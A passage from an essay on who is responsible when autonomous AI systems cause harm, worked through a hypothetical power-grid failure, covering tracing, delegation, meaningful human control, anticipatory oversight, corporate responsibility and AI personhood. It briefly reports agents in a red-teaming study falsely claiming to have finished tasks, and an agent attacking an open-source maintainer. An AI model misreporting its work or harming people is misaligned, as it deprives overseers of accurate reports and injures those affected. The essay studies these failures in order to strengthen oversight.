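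The stock example is the drunk driver, who lacks control when he crashes but could have left the car at home while he was sober. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, points out that he caused his own loss of control by drinking and then drove despite it. Either would be enough to make him blameworthy. If a stranger had spiked his lemonade, he would not be to blame for getting drunk, but he would still be to blame for driving if he had noticed he was drunk.

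Tracing works only if, at the earlier moment, the person chose freely, could have foreseen the kind of harm that might follow, and had a reasonable alternative. A driver is not to blame if kidnappers forced them to drink and drive, or if they fainted because of a medicine with no known side effects. Someone who drank three glasses of wine on a remote farm and then drove a bleeding child to hospital because no ambulance could arrive in time is probably not to blame either.

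### Forty sips

The utility seems to have met all three conditions when it bought its system. Nobody forced it to buy the system, it knew that some people die without electricity, and it still had dispatchers who could do the job instead. It therefore cannot excuse itself merely by saying that nobody could control the system on the night of the deaths.

The utility's best defence is ignorance. That defence fails if the utility is to blame for its ignorance, which also has to be established by tracing. Suppose the utility's engineers proposed a month of simulations with unusual patterns of hospital demand, and a manager skipped them to have the system ready before winter. If the simulations would have exposed the problem, the utility's ignorance traces back to that decision. The manager made it freely, knew that skipping tests can leave a fault hidden, and could have waited until spring. If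 the simulations would have found nothing, skipping them was still careless, but it does not explain the utility's ignorance, so the excuse still holds. A utility can also cause its own ignorance by agreeing to a contract that lets the developer keep the ranking method secret.

An operator that says "we could not stop it" may also have lost that ability through its own earlier choices. A driver who says he was too drunk to brake gets no sympathy, and a utility that let its dispatchers go seems to deserve none either. Individual blame is harder to assign at the utility, however. The driver got drunk in one evening, while the utility lost its dispatchers over ten years, through perhaps forty decisions about vacancies by a dozen managers. After nearly every one of those decisions, it could still have run the grid by hand, so there is very little to blame in what any one manager did.

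When a utility gradually loses the ability to operate without an AI system, responsibility belongs mainly to the people whose job was to monitor its overall dependence on the system. A board of directors that asked once a year whether the utility could get through a winter evening without the system would have seen the answer change from yes to no. If the board never asked, that failure is much easier to trace than forty small increases in dependence.

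### Delegating to a machine

Ordinary tracing is weakest when nobody foresaw the harm or acted carelessly. Porter argues that even then, responsibility goes back to the people who decided to delegate to the system.

On this account, delegating to an autonomous system differs from using a tool such as a washing machine, because the instructions do not settle in advance everything the system will do. Porter compares this to a boss who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting. The boss no longer controls the choice of room, because the assistant makes it. People who delegate therefore cannot complain afterwards that they lacked control, since they deliberately gave it up.

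In Porter's analysis, delegation has three features. The person who delegates, the principal, sets the task going, lets the delegate take their place, and authorises the delegate to act in their name. Setting something going does not by itself make someone responsible for the result. The organiser of a cricket match, for example, is not responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder. But Porter holds that when all three features are present, the consequences are as attributable to the principal as if they had acted personally.

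The power case has principals at three levels. The utility hands over the decision, the regulator approves the arrangement, and the developer "binds" the system, in Porter's word, by setting its goals, choosing its data and testing it. Hundreds of people may have contributed, so Porter counts as principals only those who made the final decision at each level. A chip factory technician whose undetected mistake ends up in the control room is not a principal. Porter also suggests requiring the principals to identify themselves and document their decisions, so an investigator can find them.

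Porter's phrase "as if they had acted personally" means that the principals are open to moral appraisal and must justify their decision to delegate, which is close to answerability and less harsh than the phrase sounds. Blame depends on how good the justification is, and Porter's standard is strict. To escape blame for an unforeseen harm, a principal must have taken reasonable care, considered moral questions such as whether the people at risk also benefit, and had a purpose good enough to justify the risk. In one of Porter's examples, Jacinta lets her self-driving car take her to the supermarket, and it injures a child. She is partly to blame if she only wanted to enjoy her new car, but she may not be if she chose it because it pollutes less or drives more safely.

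That standard is hard to accept for cars. Two people could own the same model, take the same road and have the same accident, yet only the one who bought the car for fun would be to blame. If the car is safer than a human driver, both of them put the child at less risk than a neighbour who drives an ordinary car to the same shop. Porter defends the standard by arguing that autonomous systems impose an unusual kind of risk, since they can fail in ways no human would, and that a more lenient standard would make agency laundering easier.

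For critical functions, the standard is too easy to meet. Keeping the power on is an excellent purpose, so almost any utility could claim to meet the standard. Porter adds, in reply to this kind of worry, that the case for the system should be stronger than the case for other ways of achieving the same purpose. This test is much better because the utility must compare its system with the dispatchers and with the same system under an absolute rule for hospitals.

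### Meaningful human control

Tracing starts after the harm, but designers can prepare for it by making sure that there will be a responsible person to find. This is one aim of meaningful human control, an idea that came out of the debate on autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the idea into two conditions in 2018. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues restate the conditions in *Meaningful human control* (2021) and try to make them usable for engineers.

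The *tracking* condition is that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, in which the mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. The grid system failed this condition. The reason to protect the hospital was that its patients depended on electricity, and that reason was as strong on the night of the power cut as it had been a month earlier. The system responded instead to the load on the line, which was all that had changed.

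The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or works with the system understands both what it can do and what is morally at stake. This is a requirement on the design, whereas tracing in the drunk-driver sense assigns responsibility afterwards. But if a system meets the condition, tracing a harm back should lead to a person who understood the risk.

Neither condition requires a human to approve each decision, so a system that acts within seconds could satisfy both. A control room with an operator and an override button might still meet neither.

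Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derive four properties that designers can check. One is that the system should have an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Car engineers use "operational design domain" for the roads and conditions in which an automated car can drive, and the moral version adds what the system ought and ought not to do. For example, the grid system was able to cut off a hospital, and someone should have decided beforehand whether it should ever be allowed to.

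The people and the AI should also have compatible representations of the situation and of each other's limits. An automated car is in great danger if the driver and the car's software each treat the other as in charge. In the power case, the hospital's engineers knew why the line was idle, but the system had data only on the load.

The next property is a balance between ability, authority and responsibility. Nobody should have more authority than they are able to use, or more responsibility than they have authority. A manager who signs off on an AI system's hiring recommendations without taking part in the assessment has the authority to reject them but little ability to do so well. The operator with eight seconds had the same problem more severely.

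Finally, there should be explicit links between what the system does and what people decided. Whoever makes a morally important decision should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and an investigator should be able to trace the outcome back to that decision. In the power case, this would mean keeping a record of who decided to treat hospitals as one factor among many, when, and why. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, but they think it is necessary for checking whether that condition is met.

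One difficulty with this approach is that a system might faithfully track the wrong reasons. If a utility cares only about saving money, a system that saves money in ways that harm patients still tracks the utility's reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) cites Herman Veluwenkamp's answer that the system must track reasons that really count, whether or not they move the people in charge. This rules out the utility's system, but people can still disagree about what counts most when a hospital, a water plant and ten thousand cold homes all need the same electricity. For a critical function, that question is for the public to decide, and engineers cannot settle it by designing the system well.

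### May the system be used at all?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny that responsibility gaps exist. They instead want to use meaningful human control to close control gaps, in which an agent has less control than it morally should. In practice, they say, such an agent exposes other people to a morally unacceptable risk.

A drunk driver has a control gap from the moment he starts the engine, even if he gets home without hitting anyone, while a sober and careful driver who has an accident because the sun dazzles her has none. A control gap can therefore exist for years without causing harm, and an inspector can find it before it does.

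Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that there is a duty to prevent or close such gaps, which they call the duty of moral control. It is a *second-order* duty, meaning a duty to make sure one can fulfil one's other duties. For example, a surgeon has a duty not to injure patients, and therefore a second-order duty to sleep before operating. A machine cannot have duties of this kind, so the duty falls on its "enablers", including its designers, manufacturers and regulators.

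They describe four ways to fulfil it. Engineers could turn the machine into a real moral agent, which nobody yet knows how to do, or they could give its operators meaningful control. The other two ways reduce the risk, so that the system needs less control. Safety engineering puts barriers around the system to prevent accidents or limit the damage, such as a backup generator. Social control restricts where and how people may use the system, for example by requiring drones to stay away from built-up areas.

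When nobody fully understands a system, reducing the risk it poses is often more practical than making it easier to understand. If a utility wires hospitals so that its AI system has no access to their power lines, the way the system ranks hospitals won't affect their supply, even if the neural network remains opaque.

The duty of moral control also changes when people have to ask about responsibility. They ask beforehand whether the risk is acceptable, rather than waiting for a harm and then looking for someone to blame. If the risk is unacceptable and nobody can reduce it, the system should not run the function. This approach especially suits critical functions because, by the time an inquiry finds who was to blame, a utility may have no human dispatchers left to take over from the system.

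How much risk is acceptable is harder to say. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reject the view that a machine is good enough once it makes fewer mistakes than a person, since society may reasonably expect more of machines, but they offer no figure. They also say that a control gap in a machine is always due to a failure by its enablers. This seems too strong, because a system could carry an unacceptable risk that no known test could have revealed. It would have a control gap by their definition, even though its designers may have done everything anyone could ask of them.

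### Setting the terms before an agent acts

AI agents make control harder because they carry out tasks in many small steps. Baum and colleagues imagine the head of a research group who has an agent handle her correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves every message, she saves no time. If she only looks at general patterns afterwards, she may notice a problem too late. Over one week the agent declines several meetings, each for a good reason. Most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She would never have chosen this pattern, and she could not see it from any single refusal.

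Baum and colleagues propose *anticipatory oversight*, in which the person in charge sets the conditions before the agent starts work. She writes a *normative agenda* that states the agent's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must stop and ask a human. After each period of work, she checks the records against the agenda and revises the agenda. For example, the head of the research group would presumably add a rule that students come before journalists.

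An agenda has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it. Baum and colleagues list training, limits inside the agent, and outside barriers such as restricted network access as ways to do this. They also require that the agenda express reasons and their exceptions instead of a flat list of rules, that the records be readable enough for a person to spot patterns across many actions, and that revisions take effect quickly and reliably. With such records, a weekly review at the utility could have shown one hospital moving down the list while its generators were running.

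This arrangement also helps identify who should answer when something goes wrong. The person in charge should answer if the agenda was poor or nobody read the records. The provider should answer if the agenda was sound but the system did not follow it. If everyone did their part and harm occurred anyway, the person in charge still owes an explanation but should not be blamed.

Baum and colleagues conclude that if a high-risk agent needs anticipatory oversight and present technology cannot support it, organisations should postpone using the agent. They think this is probably the situation now, partly because of a study in which researchers tested working agents by attacking them and found eleven kinds of failure, including agents reporting that they had finished tasks when they had not.

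Baum and colleagues limit their proposal to one person supervising one or more agents, and say that it needs further work before it can apply to institutions or to several people who share the oversight. It therefore does not yet cover the cases that matter most here, such as a power grid, where the utility, the developer and the regulator are all institutions. Baum and colleagues also recognise that an agenda can produce documents and review meetings that satisfy an inspector but change nothing. A review that never leads to a revision is a reasonable warning sign, although it could also mean that the agenda was good.

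### How far back, and to whom?

A sceptic may object that tracing goes back too far. The directors who bought the grid system could foresee that a hospital might lose power, but not that ten years later factories and a neighbouring utility would also depend on the system. On this view, it would be unfair to blame the directors for everything that followed.

The remedy is to work backwards from the harm and stop at the first decision where someone had enough knowledge and control to prevent it. Every time the utility renewed its contract or left a dispatcher's post empty, someone knew more about the system than the original buyers did. This method also has a practical advantage, since it usually leads to people who are still alive and employed.

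Competition raises doubts about whether the principals choose freely. Porter assumes that they do, but concedes that people may one day be unable to opt out of using such systems. Competitive pressure is still different from coercion. If a haulage firm makes its drivers work through the night because it might otherwise lose contracts to rivals that do the same, few people would accept this as an excuse when an exhausted driver kills someone.

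Competitive pressure is a better excuse when refusing to use a risky system would protect nobody. If a careful company would go bankrupt and a reckless one would take over its customers, using the system might be the least bad option. Tracing should then continue to whoever set the terms of the competition. A regulator that rewards the cheapest utility has helped create the pressure, and can remove much of that pressure by imposing the same hospital rule on every utility.

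A manager who arrives in the system's tenth year did not choose it, so the manager's responsibility can be traced back only to their first day. From then on, the manager has a forward-looking responsibility, which *Responsibility beyond control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) describes as a duty to "see to it" that something happens. For instance, the director of a bus company has to make sure that the company hires qualified drivers and inspects its vehicles, but has not failed in this duty if a freak storm causes a crash.

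People normally have such duties only for what they can already influence. But as van de Poel and Sand argue, someone can reasonably take responsibility for something they don't yet control if they can expect to gain control of it. For example, a resident worried about dangerous traffic may run for the city council to address it. Taking responsibility in this way is usually admirable and optional, but it can become obligatory when the problem is serious, falls within the person's authority, and is one they are unusually able to solve. All three conditions apply to the new manager, who also accepted the job. "I inherited it" is therefore a good excuse in the first week but a poor one after three years, unless the manager has at least begun to train dispatchers or removed the hospital lines from the system's control.

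Tracing may also lead to someone who never exercised judgment, such as an executive who signed the approval without reading it. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable for a harm only if it reflects their judgment and they had an opportunity in the situation to respond to the reasons against what they did. An executive who never thought about hospitals might seem to meet neither condition.

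Baum and colleagues adopt a reply by their co-author Maximilian Kiener. Kiener accepts that answerability requires an opportunity, but says that an earlier opportunity to take precautions is enough. The executive could have read the document or asked someone who understood it, and so has to answer for failing to think.

This reply works less well for some people who sign forms than for others. A benefits reviewer with 29 seconds per case has no time to take precautions, and can avoid approving bad decisions only by refusing the work. An investigator who traces a wrongful rejection to the reviewer's signature should keep tracing it to the person who set the quota.

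### The power case, condition by condition

The table applies these conditions to the three organisations in the power case. A "yes" makes it harder for the organisation to avoid blame.

| Condition | Utility | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| It chose freely | Yes: it could have left its dispatchers in charge | Yes: it could have declined to supply a system that changes its own priorities in service | Yes: it could have refused approval |
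| It could foresee the kind of harm | Yes: it knew that some people die without power | Yes, if it knew that the priorities could shift in service | Yes, if it asked how the system protected hospitals, as it should have |
| It had a reasonable alternative | Probably: an absolute rule for hospitals | Probably: an alarm whenever a hospital's priority fell | Yes: approval on condition that hospitals had fixed protection |
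| It could still correct the system in service | Yes, through the settings, though its operator had only eight seconds | Only if its contract let it monitor the system | Yes, by ordering changes |
| Someone who understood the risk made the decision | Unknown without its configuration records | Unknown without its design records | Unknown without its approval file |

The utility has the most to explain. A rule against ever cutting power to hospitals would have kept the power on. The innocent explanation holds only if the utility had a good reason to treat hospitals as just one factor among many. It might show, for example, that protecting every hospital in a severe shortage would leave too few lines to cut and could bring down the whole grid. It would still have to explain why nobody received a warning when a hospital's priority dropped.

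Responsibility depends largely on what the developer told the utility. If the developer warned plainly that priorities would shift and the utility declined an offered way to lock them, the utility made the decisive choice. If the developer presented the system as one the utility could configure once and leave alone, the developer shares the blame for the missing alarm.

The regulator did not design or configure any part of the system, but it had clear authority to make a rule about hospitals and faced no competitive pressure. If its staff approved the system after reading only the utility's own summary, they are in the same position as the executive who signed without reading.

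The table does not include the operator who came on shift that evening. The operator had not chosen the system, had no say in its settings, and had eight seconds to discover that a line that looked idle led to a hospital.

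## When no one is at fault: accepting, inheriting or giving up responsibility

Suppose the utility in the power case had done everything right. It treated hospitals as one factor among many because protecting them all could have brought down the grid. It tested the system for a year, kept enough dispatchers to run the grid by hand, and fitted an alarm that sounded whenever a hospital's priority fell. The developer disclosed everything it knew, and the regulator ran its own trials. On the winter evening, a kind of fault no engineer had seen before silenced the alarm, and the same two patients died.

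If an inquiry into deaths reviews every document and finds nobody to blame, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call the deaths an accident. Other philosophers think somebody should still answer to the families, but they disagree about how a person can come to owe an answer without having done anything wrong. A few would leave the responsibility gap open.

### A signature before the switch

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, the philosophers Champagne and Tonkens (2013) accept Sparrow's claim that neither the programmer nor the machine can justly be blamed for an autonomous weapon's crime. But they think he overlooked a third candidate, a general or president who agrees before the weapons are deployed to accept blame and punishment for whatever they do. Giving this "blank check" would be a condition of holding a prestigious office, much as a ship's captain answers for her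 officers' conduct even when she did not cause it. If nobody agrees to these terms, the army should not use the weapons.

Ten years later, *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2023) extended the idea to all robots and compared it with other ways of finding someone to blame.

| | Before the harm | After the harm |
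|---|---|---|
| The person volunteers | Blank check | Martyr |
| Other people choose the person | Framing | Scapegoat |

They reject framing and scapegoating because the person never agreed to take the blame. They reject martyrdom because a decent community should not punish people for things they had no part in, even if they ask for it. They say a Hollywood celebrity, for example, cannot ask to go to prison for the genocide in Darfur.

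However, the table allows for an awkward case. The utility could pay a retired engineer a high salary and give him only one duty, to go to prison if its system ever kills someone. Because he volunteers beforehand, he has signed a blank check. Yet few people would think his imprisonment answered for the deaths.

The retired engineer has no say over whether the system runs, because if he refuses, the utility hires someone else. Being paid does not disqualify him, since chief executives are also paid partly for bearing responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens can exclude him because, on their account, the person who vouches for a robot also switches it on. The harm would not have happened without that person's consent, and the prospect of punishment gives them a reason to keep testing. A promise to answer for harm therefore means more than a paid scapegoat's only if the signer can stop the system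 by refusing and knows enough about it to give a meaningful answer afterwards.

Critical functions make the first requirement hard to meet. In the system's first year, if the chief executive refuses to sign, the dispatchers stay in charge. By the tenth year, if the utility has let the dispatchers go, refusing causes blackouts, so she has little choice. Champagne and Tonkens say that someone who signs under coercion is not liable and that the coercer probably is, but here the pressure comes from the utility's own past decisions. In the careful version of the case, the utility has kept its dispatchers, so she can still refuse without causing blackouts, and her signature is meaningful.

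### What a promise can create

Kiener (2025) also thinks that people can take on responsibility by an act of will. He treats this as a possible *normative power*, meaning an ability to change what one owes by communicating the intention to do so, as in promising. But Champagne and Tonkens report that he denies anyone can take on blame this way, since blame requires fault and people don't become at fault by declaring themselves to blame.

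They reply that indirect fault is enough if the person consented to it. Anyone who activates an autonomous robot should know that it could cause harm, even if they can't know that it will, and recklessness is blameworthy. This reply seems to concede the point. The chief executive is to blame for a reckless activation whether or not she signed anything, and if the utility took every reasonable precaution, her signature did not make her careless. Agreeing to forfeit her bonus or her job might make her more careful beforehand. But just as someone who has to repay a friend's loan as its guarantor did not borrow the money, a chief executive who loses her bonus or job under such an agreement has not necessarily done wrong.

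Kiener proposes instead that people can make themselves answerable, before or after the harm, provided they were involved in developing or using the system. This condition excludes the celebrity. Champagne and Tonkens object that perhaps nobody will come forward afterwards, and that an offer made after the deaths comes too late to deter them. Both points are correct. Their complaint about injustice has less force, because it concerns punishment. A court should refuse to imprison the utility's chief engineer for a blameless mistake, even if she asks it to, but there is no reason to stop her from sitting down with the families to explain what happened to the alarm.

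An engineer who tells the families "bring your questions to me, and I will get them answered" gives them someone to ask. Without her, they may not know whom to ask, because the utility refers them to the developer, the developer to the company that made the alarm, and that company back to the utility. Kiener argues that even a careful lorry driver owes an account to the parents of a child he has killed. If so, the utility already owes the families one, but the engineer's offer still helps them get it. The offer also puts her under an obligation. If she stops returning their calls, she wrongs them in a way that a colleague who never made the offer does not.

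Several people can make such an offer together. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who thinks a tumour may be malignant. An AI system with a better record than his rates the tumour as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. Without the system, he would have trusted his own judgement.

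Deferring was more likely to turn out well, and it is hard to blame him for it. Lang and colleagues propose that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies each voluntarily take on some responsibility, though none of them is strictly to blame. They borrow the term *forced supererogation* for this situation, in which each party must either do more than duty requires or do something wrong without being blameworthy.

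Sharing responsibility is fairer than leaving it all to the radiologist, who was only the last person to handle the case. But it could recreate the problem of many hands, with four parties expressing regret and none changing anything. To avoid this, each party should take responsibility for what it can act on. The radiologist can tell the family why he deferred, the hospital can decide when a disagreement should lead to a biopsy, and the developer can find out why the system was so confident.

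Nobody should have to rely on volunteers to answer for a critical function. The utility can write the duty to answer into a job description before the first winter, so that whoever takes the job accepts it. Champagne and Tonkens say that this does not frame the person, because they agreed to a well-defined role. A careful person can also fairly accept a duty to explain without knowing what will go wrong, which is not true of a duty to take the blame.

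### The parent and the dog owner

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argues that computing professionals have a duty, not just the option, to take responsibility for the systems they design, even when they are not to blame for the harm these systems cause. Goetze bases this duty on *vicarious responsibility*, in which one party answers for what another did, and calls the tie between the two parties *moral entanglement*.

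Parenthood is the familiar model for accepting responsibility without fault. The philosopher David Enoch, whom Champagne and Tonkens quote, imagines a teenage son who commits a crime that his parents neither encouraged nor caused through bad parenting. Still, something is wrong with a parent who merely points out, correctly, that the crime was not theirs. People expect a parent to apologise and perhaps help repair the damage.

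Champagne and Tonkens reply that an autonomous robot has no parents. But people did make it, so the problem is that it has far too many possible parents. Hundreds of engineers may have worked on the grid system, and one of them may have written a small part of it seven years ago and then left to design video games. Her connection to the deaths is much weaker than a parent's connection to a son who lives at home. Parents' ties also loosen, and we do not normally expect them to answer for a child of forty.

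The utility's position is more like a dog owner's. If a new leash snaps and the dog bites a neighbour, nobody needs to blame the owner for the bite, but the owner should ask after the neighbour, offer to pay the doctor, and buy a different kind of leash. These duties come from keeping the dog, not from having trained it, and they pass to the next owner along with the dog.

This explains how someone can inherit responsibility for a system they had no part in choosing. A manager who joins the utility a week after the deaths has no personal connection to them, but the utility does, and the manager now speaks for the utility. In the same way, a new prime minister can apologise for what the state did before they were born. The families would be right to expect an apology from the new manager, whereas one from a passer-by would be baffling.

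Goetze's claim about professionals still applies in part to the engineers. They know things the utility does not, such as which other customers use the same type of alarm. They need not confess to anything, but if they hear of the deaths and say nothing, they are at fault from then on.

### Can the company itself be responsible?

If the utility can owe an apology, perhaps it can also be responsible in its own right. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues that some organisations are agents over and above their members. He reasons that social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without attributing goals and beliefs to them, and that we should provisionally accept whatever our best explanations require. An organisation is fit to bear responsibility if it can make judgements about right and wrong and respond to them, has access to the relevant information, and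 controls its choices.

One reason to distinguish a group from its members is that a group can hold a view that none of its members share. Suppose the utility's three directors agree to treat hospitals as one factor among many only if three conditions are met. They vote on each condition separately, as the company usually does.

| | The system's forecasts are reliable | Hospitals' generators are dependable | Protecting every hospital would endanger the grid | So hospitals should be one factor among many |
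|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each point passes by two votes to one, so the board adopts the policy. If the directors had voted on the policy itself, they would have rejected it unanimously. If the families ask the directors why they thought the policy was right, each can truthfully say that they did not think it was, and only the company has a reason for the policy.

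The directors still took part in the decision. They accepted the voting procedure, could all read the result, and could each have asked for a second vote. List agrees that individuals remain responsible as far as they carried out, authorised or designed what the group did. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that where individual responsibility does not cover all of the harm, recognising organisations as responsible can avoid some of the resulting gaps.

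Blaming the organisation does not help much in the careful version of the power case. An organisation can be at fault when no member is, for example because its procedures let warnings get lost between departments. But this utility's procedures were sound, so it has the same excuse as its staff. Although it can still answer to the families and pay them, it is not to blame either.

List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or at least its legal representative, is fit to bear responsibility for what it does. No one has shown that current systems meet his conditions for bearing responsibility, so in practice each would need a guarantor who accepts full responsibility for it, backed by assets or insurance. He also favours an "ethical black box", which would record a system's data for investigators as a flight recorder does. He wants to stop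 people escaping the consequences of a harmful decision by saying that "the algorithm did it".

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that the guarantor arrangement fills the gap by putting a burden on someone who is not at fault. After a hurricane, we do not hold someone responsible just to avoid having no one to blame. If the aim is to compensate victims, a no-fault insurance scheme could do that. The most plausible guarantor is the company, so the proposal may just be ordinary corporate responsibility.

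That last point is probably right, but it is no drawback for a utility. The unfairness objection is convincing when the burden is prison or disgrace, but weaker when a company applies for a licence, knows the terms, and profits from the system. An insurer could pay the families promptly without anyone ever telling them what happened. A guarantor for a critical function should therefore have to explain what happened as well as pay, and it needs access to the developer's records to give that explanation.

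A more practical worry is that individuals will use the firm's responsibility to avoid their own. In the Robodebt scandal, the state paid billions, while most of the officials responsible paid nothing and were not imprisoned. Champagne and Tonkens say that societies accept the punishment of corporations partly because real people eventually bear the cost of the fines. When the corporation is a regional monopoly, those people may be its customers. If the utility raises its prices after paying a fine, the dead patients' families pay part of that fine through their electricity bills.

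If investigators look for individual fault first and then turn to the company for whatever is left, the company's responsibility adds to that of its managers. But if the company settles on the first day and the investigation ends, its responsibility replaces theirs. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* considers groups that include both people and AI systems, and a control room could be such a group. Treating a control room as an agent with its own responsibility would give people another way to avoid theirs, so investigators would still need to look for individual fault first.

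### Arresting the ship

There is sometimes no firm to hold responsible. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. The agent keeps running after its owner dies, and years later it causes harm. They propose making such an agent a person for certain legal purposes.

Leibo and colleagues see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that communities hand out, together or separately, to solve practical problems. Calling an AI agent a person in this sense does not imply that it is conscious or deserves a vote. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, largely to protect it. Maritime law treats a ship somewhat like a person so that damage can be paid for even if the owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies. A court can arrest the ship itself and sell it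 to cover the damage. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI agent's money or "arrest" its software.

Arresting an AI agent may be less effective than arresting a ship, which is valuable and can be in only one harbour at a time. It would stop the agent from doing further harm if the court could reach every copy, but it would compensate victims only if the agent had money, and it may have none. The law could require a deposit before an agent starts work, but whoever paid it would usually be the right person to sue.

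The main objection is that personhood would give controllers another way to avoid responsibility. When the European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", the roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom List cites, replied that manufacturers were merely trying to escape responsibility for their machines. A company could make each of its agents a separate legal person with a small bank account, and leave victims to sue the agent instead of the company. List answers that making corporations legal persons did not absolve their directors. That is true in principle, but in practice many directors have used corporate personhood to avoid responsibility.

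Blaming the machine has an old precedent. Champagne and Tonkens recount that in 1386 the town of Falaise in Normandy dressed a pig in new clothes and hanged it before a crowd for harming infants. The spectators may have been satisfied, but a trial like that also lets the pig's owner escape blame.

Personhood therefore makes sense only as a last resort, after a proper search for a responsible human or company has failed, and it should never reduce what they owe if they are found later. It might have helped with the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer while its operator stayed hidden. It would help very little in a critical function, where an identifiable, licensed body has put the system in charge. If a regulator ever finds an agent with no owner running a power grid, the regulator will also have to explain how that happened.

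### Leaving the gap open

All these proposals assume that someone ought to be held responsible. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022) asks what would be so bad about a future with much less human responsibility.

The philosopher John Danaher argues that many people who suffer a grave wrong want someone punished for it, and they look to the law to manage that desire. If a machine caused the harm and no one deserves punishment, the desire has no proper target. He calls this a *retribution gap*. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, summarises Danaher's worry as a loss of public trust in the rule of law.

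This is a prediction about how people will react, and it can be true even if their desire for retribution is mistaken. The philosopher Peter Königs replies that the law can impose sanctions for forward-looking reasons, such as preventing the next disaster, and that these can also satisfy the public. In the power case, a regulator could order every utility to replace its alarms, but it is uncertain whether that would calm the families. In the surveys about bail decisions, respondents cared more about hearing a justification than about blame. This mildly supports Königs's reply, but unlike the families, the respondents had not lost a relative.

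Gogoshin goes further and doubts that blame is worth saving. Its defenders say it discourages wrongdoing, teaches moral sensitivity, or lets victims protest. Gogoshin argues that the whole practice is flawed and does documented harm, and that AI does not threaten the benefits that matter. In Gogoshin's view, wrongdoers should not simply get away with what they did, but justice does not require making them suffer.

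Someone who accepts much of this can still want an answer for the families. The usual sceptical arguments attack the idea that people *deserve* blame or praise simply for what they did. Gogoshin grants that these arguments do not count against responsibility as answerability. A utility that stops blaming people can still explain why the power went off, and its staff may explain it more frankly if they no longer fear blame.

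Munch, Mainz and Bjerring argue that some gaps are good because being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for a person. If a machine does the harm instead, nobody becomes a wrongdoer. Gogoshin lists them with Danaher as rare exceptions in a debate that takes the value of responsibility for granted. Sparing people from wrongdoing is a benefit only where a human would have been at fault. A dispatcher who cut off the hospital after a faultless check would have done nothing wrong, so replacing her with a machine would not spare her any guilt. The benefit also goes to the decision-maker while someone else bears the harm, so a patient has little reason to prefer a worse system because it keeps the staff's consciences clear.

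In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues for welcoming some gaps when every option sacrifices something important. If there is power for only one of two hospitals, for example, people at the other may die however carefully someone chooses. He says people can cope with such a choice by persuading themselves that it was not really tragic, passing it to someone else, or making it and living with it. Passing it to another human only moves the burden, while a machine may remove some of it, provided we accept that nobody is responsible for the result.

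The person who decides to use the machine has also made a tragic choice, though anyone who has worked in an emergency ward will see the attraction. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department centre for security studies, makes a similar point about commanders, who bear some burden whether or not they use an AI system. A commander who rejects a more precise system in favour of a familiar but less discriminating human process "does not preserve moral innocence by abstention", and one who uses the system may be abdicating responsibility.

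### Who may waive an explanation?

The case for leaving gaps open is strongest in private life. Someone who can help only one of two friends may toss a coin and explain the choice to nobody. A public authority, however, makes decisions for people who cannot opt out, and it can fairly expect them to comply only if it is willing to give them reasons that they can challenge. Those people are entitled to the reasons, and an official cannot give up that entitlement on their behalf, even when the choice was painful.

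This applies even when a private company runs the function. The utility has power over the hospital because the state licensed it to supply the region, and that monopoly comes with a duty to explain how the utility uses it.

Danaher's argument can survive if it is limited to carrying out a rule, as opposed to making one. In December 1969, the United States drew capsules containing birthdays from a glass jar to decide which young men to draft first. No official had the dreadful task of picking particular men. Statisticians soon noticed that men born late in the year were more likely to be called early, apparently because the capsules had not been mixed well enough. The men had a right to ask why, and they could ask the officials who had chosen and run the lottery.

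A power grid could work in a similar way. If the public has debated the order of disconnection beforehand and a named official has signed it, nobody in the control room needs to carry the guilt of choosing between two hospitals. When patients' families ask why their hospital lost power, that official can show them the rule, the system's data from that night, and the alarm that failed. The families may still be angry and may think the rule was wrong, but they will know which official to complain to.

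## What the law does to keep someone liable

The dead patients' families can sue even if philosophers disagree about who was to blame. Courts regularly order people to pay for harm they did not intend, and sometimes for harm they took every care to avoid. Whether the families would win depends on what they have to prove, and proving it can be much harder when a machine has replaced the dispatcher.

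### Four ways to sue over a power cut

In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) examine the possible claims under English law and say that other common-law countries, such as the United States and Australia, have the same problems.

The most common claim is negligence. The families would have to show that the utility failed to take reasonable care and that this kind of harm was foreseeable, but the utility need not have foreseen the generator tests. In the original version of the case, where nobody received a warning when a hospital's priority fell, the families have a good chance of winning. In the careful version they would probably lose, because negligence law requires only reasonable care. Burton and colleagues expect that a firm that follows the manufacturer's guidance will rarely be at fault.

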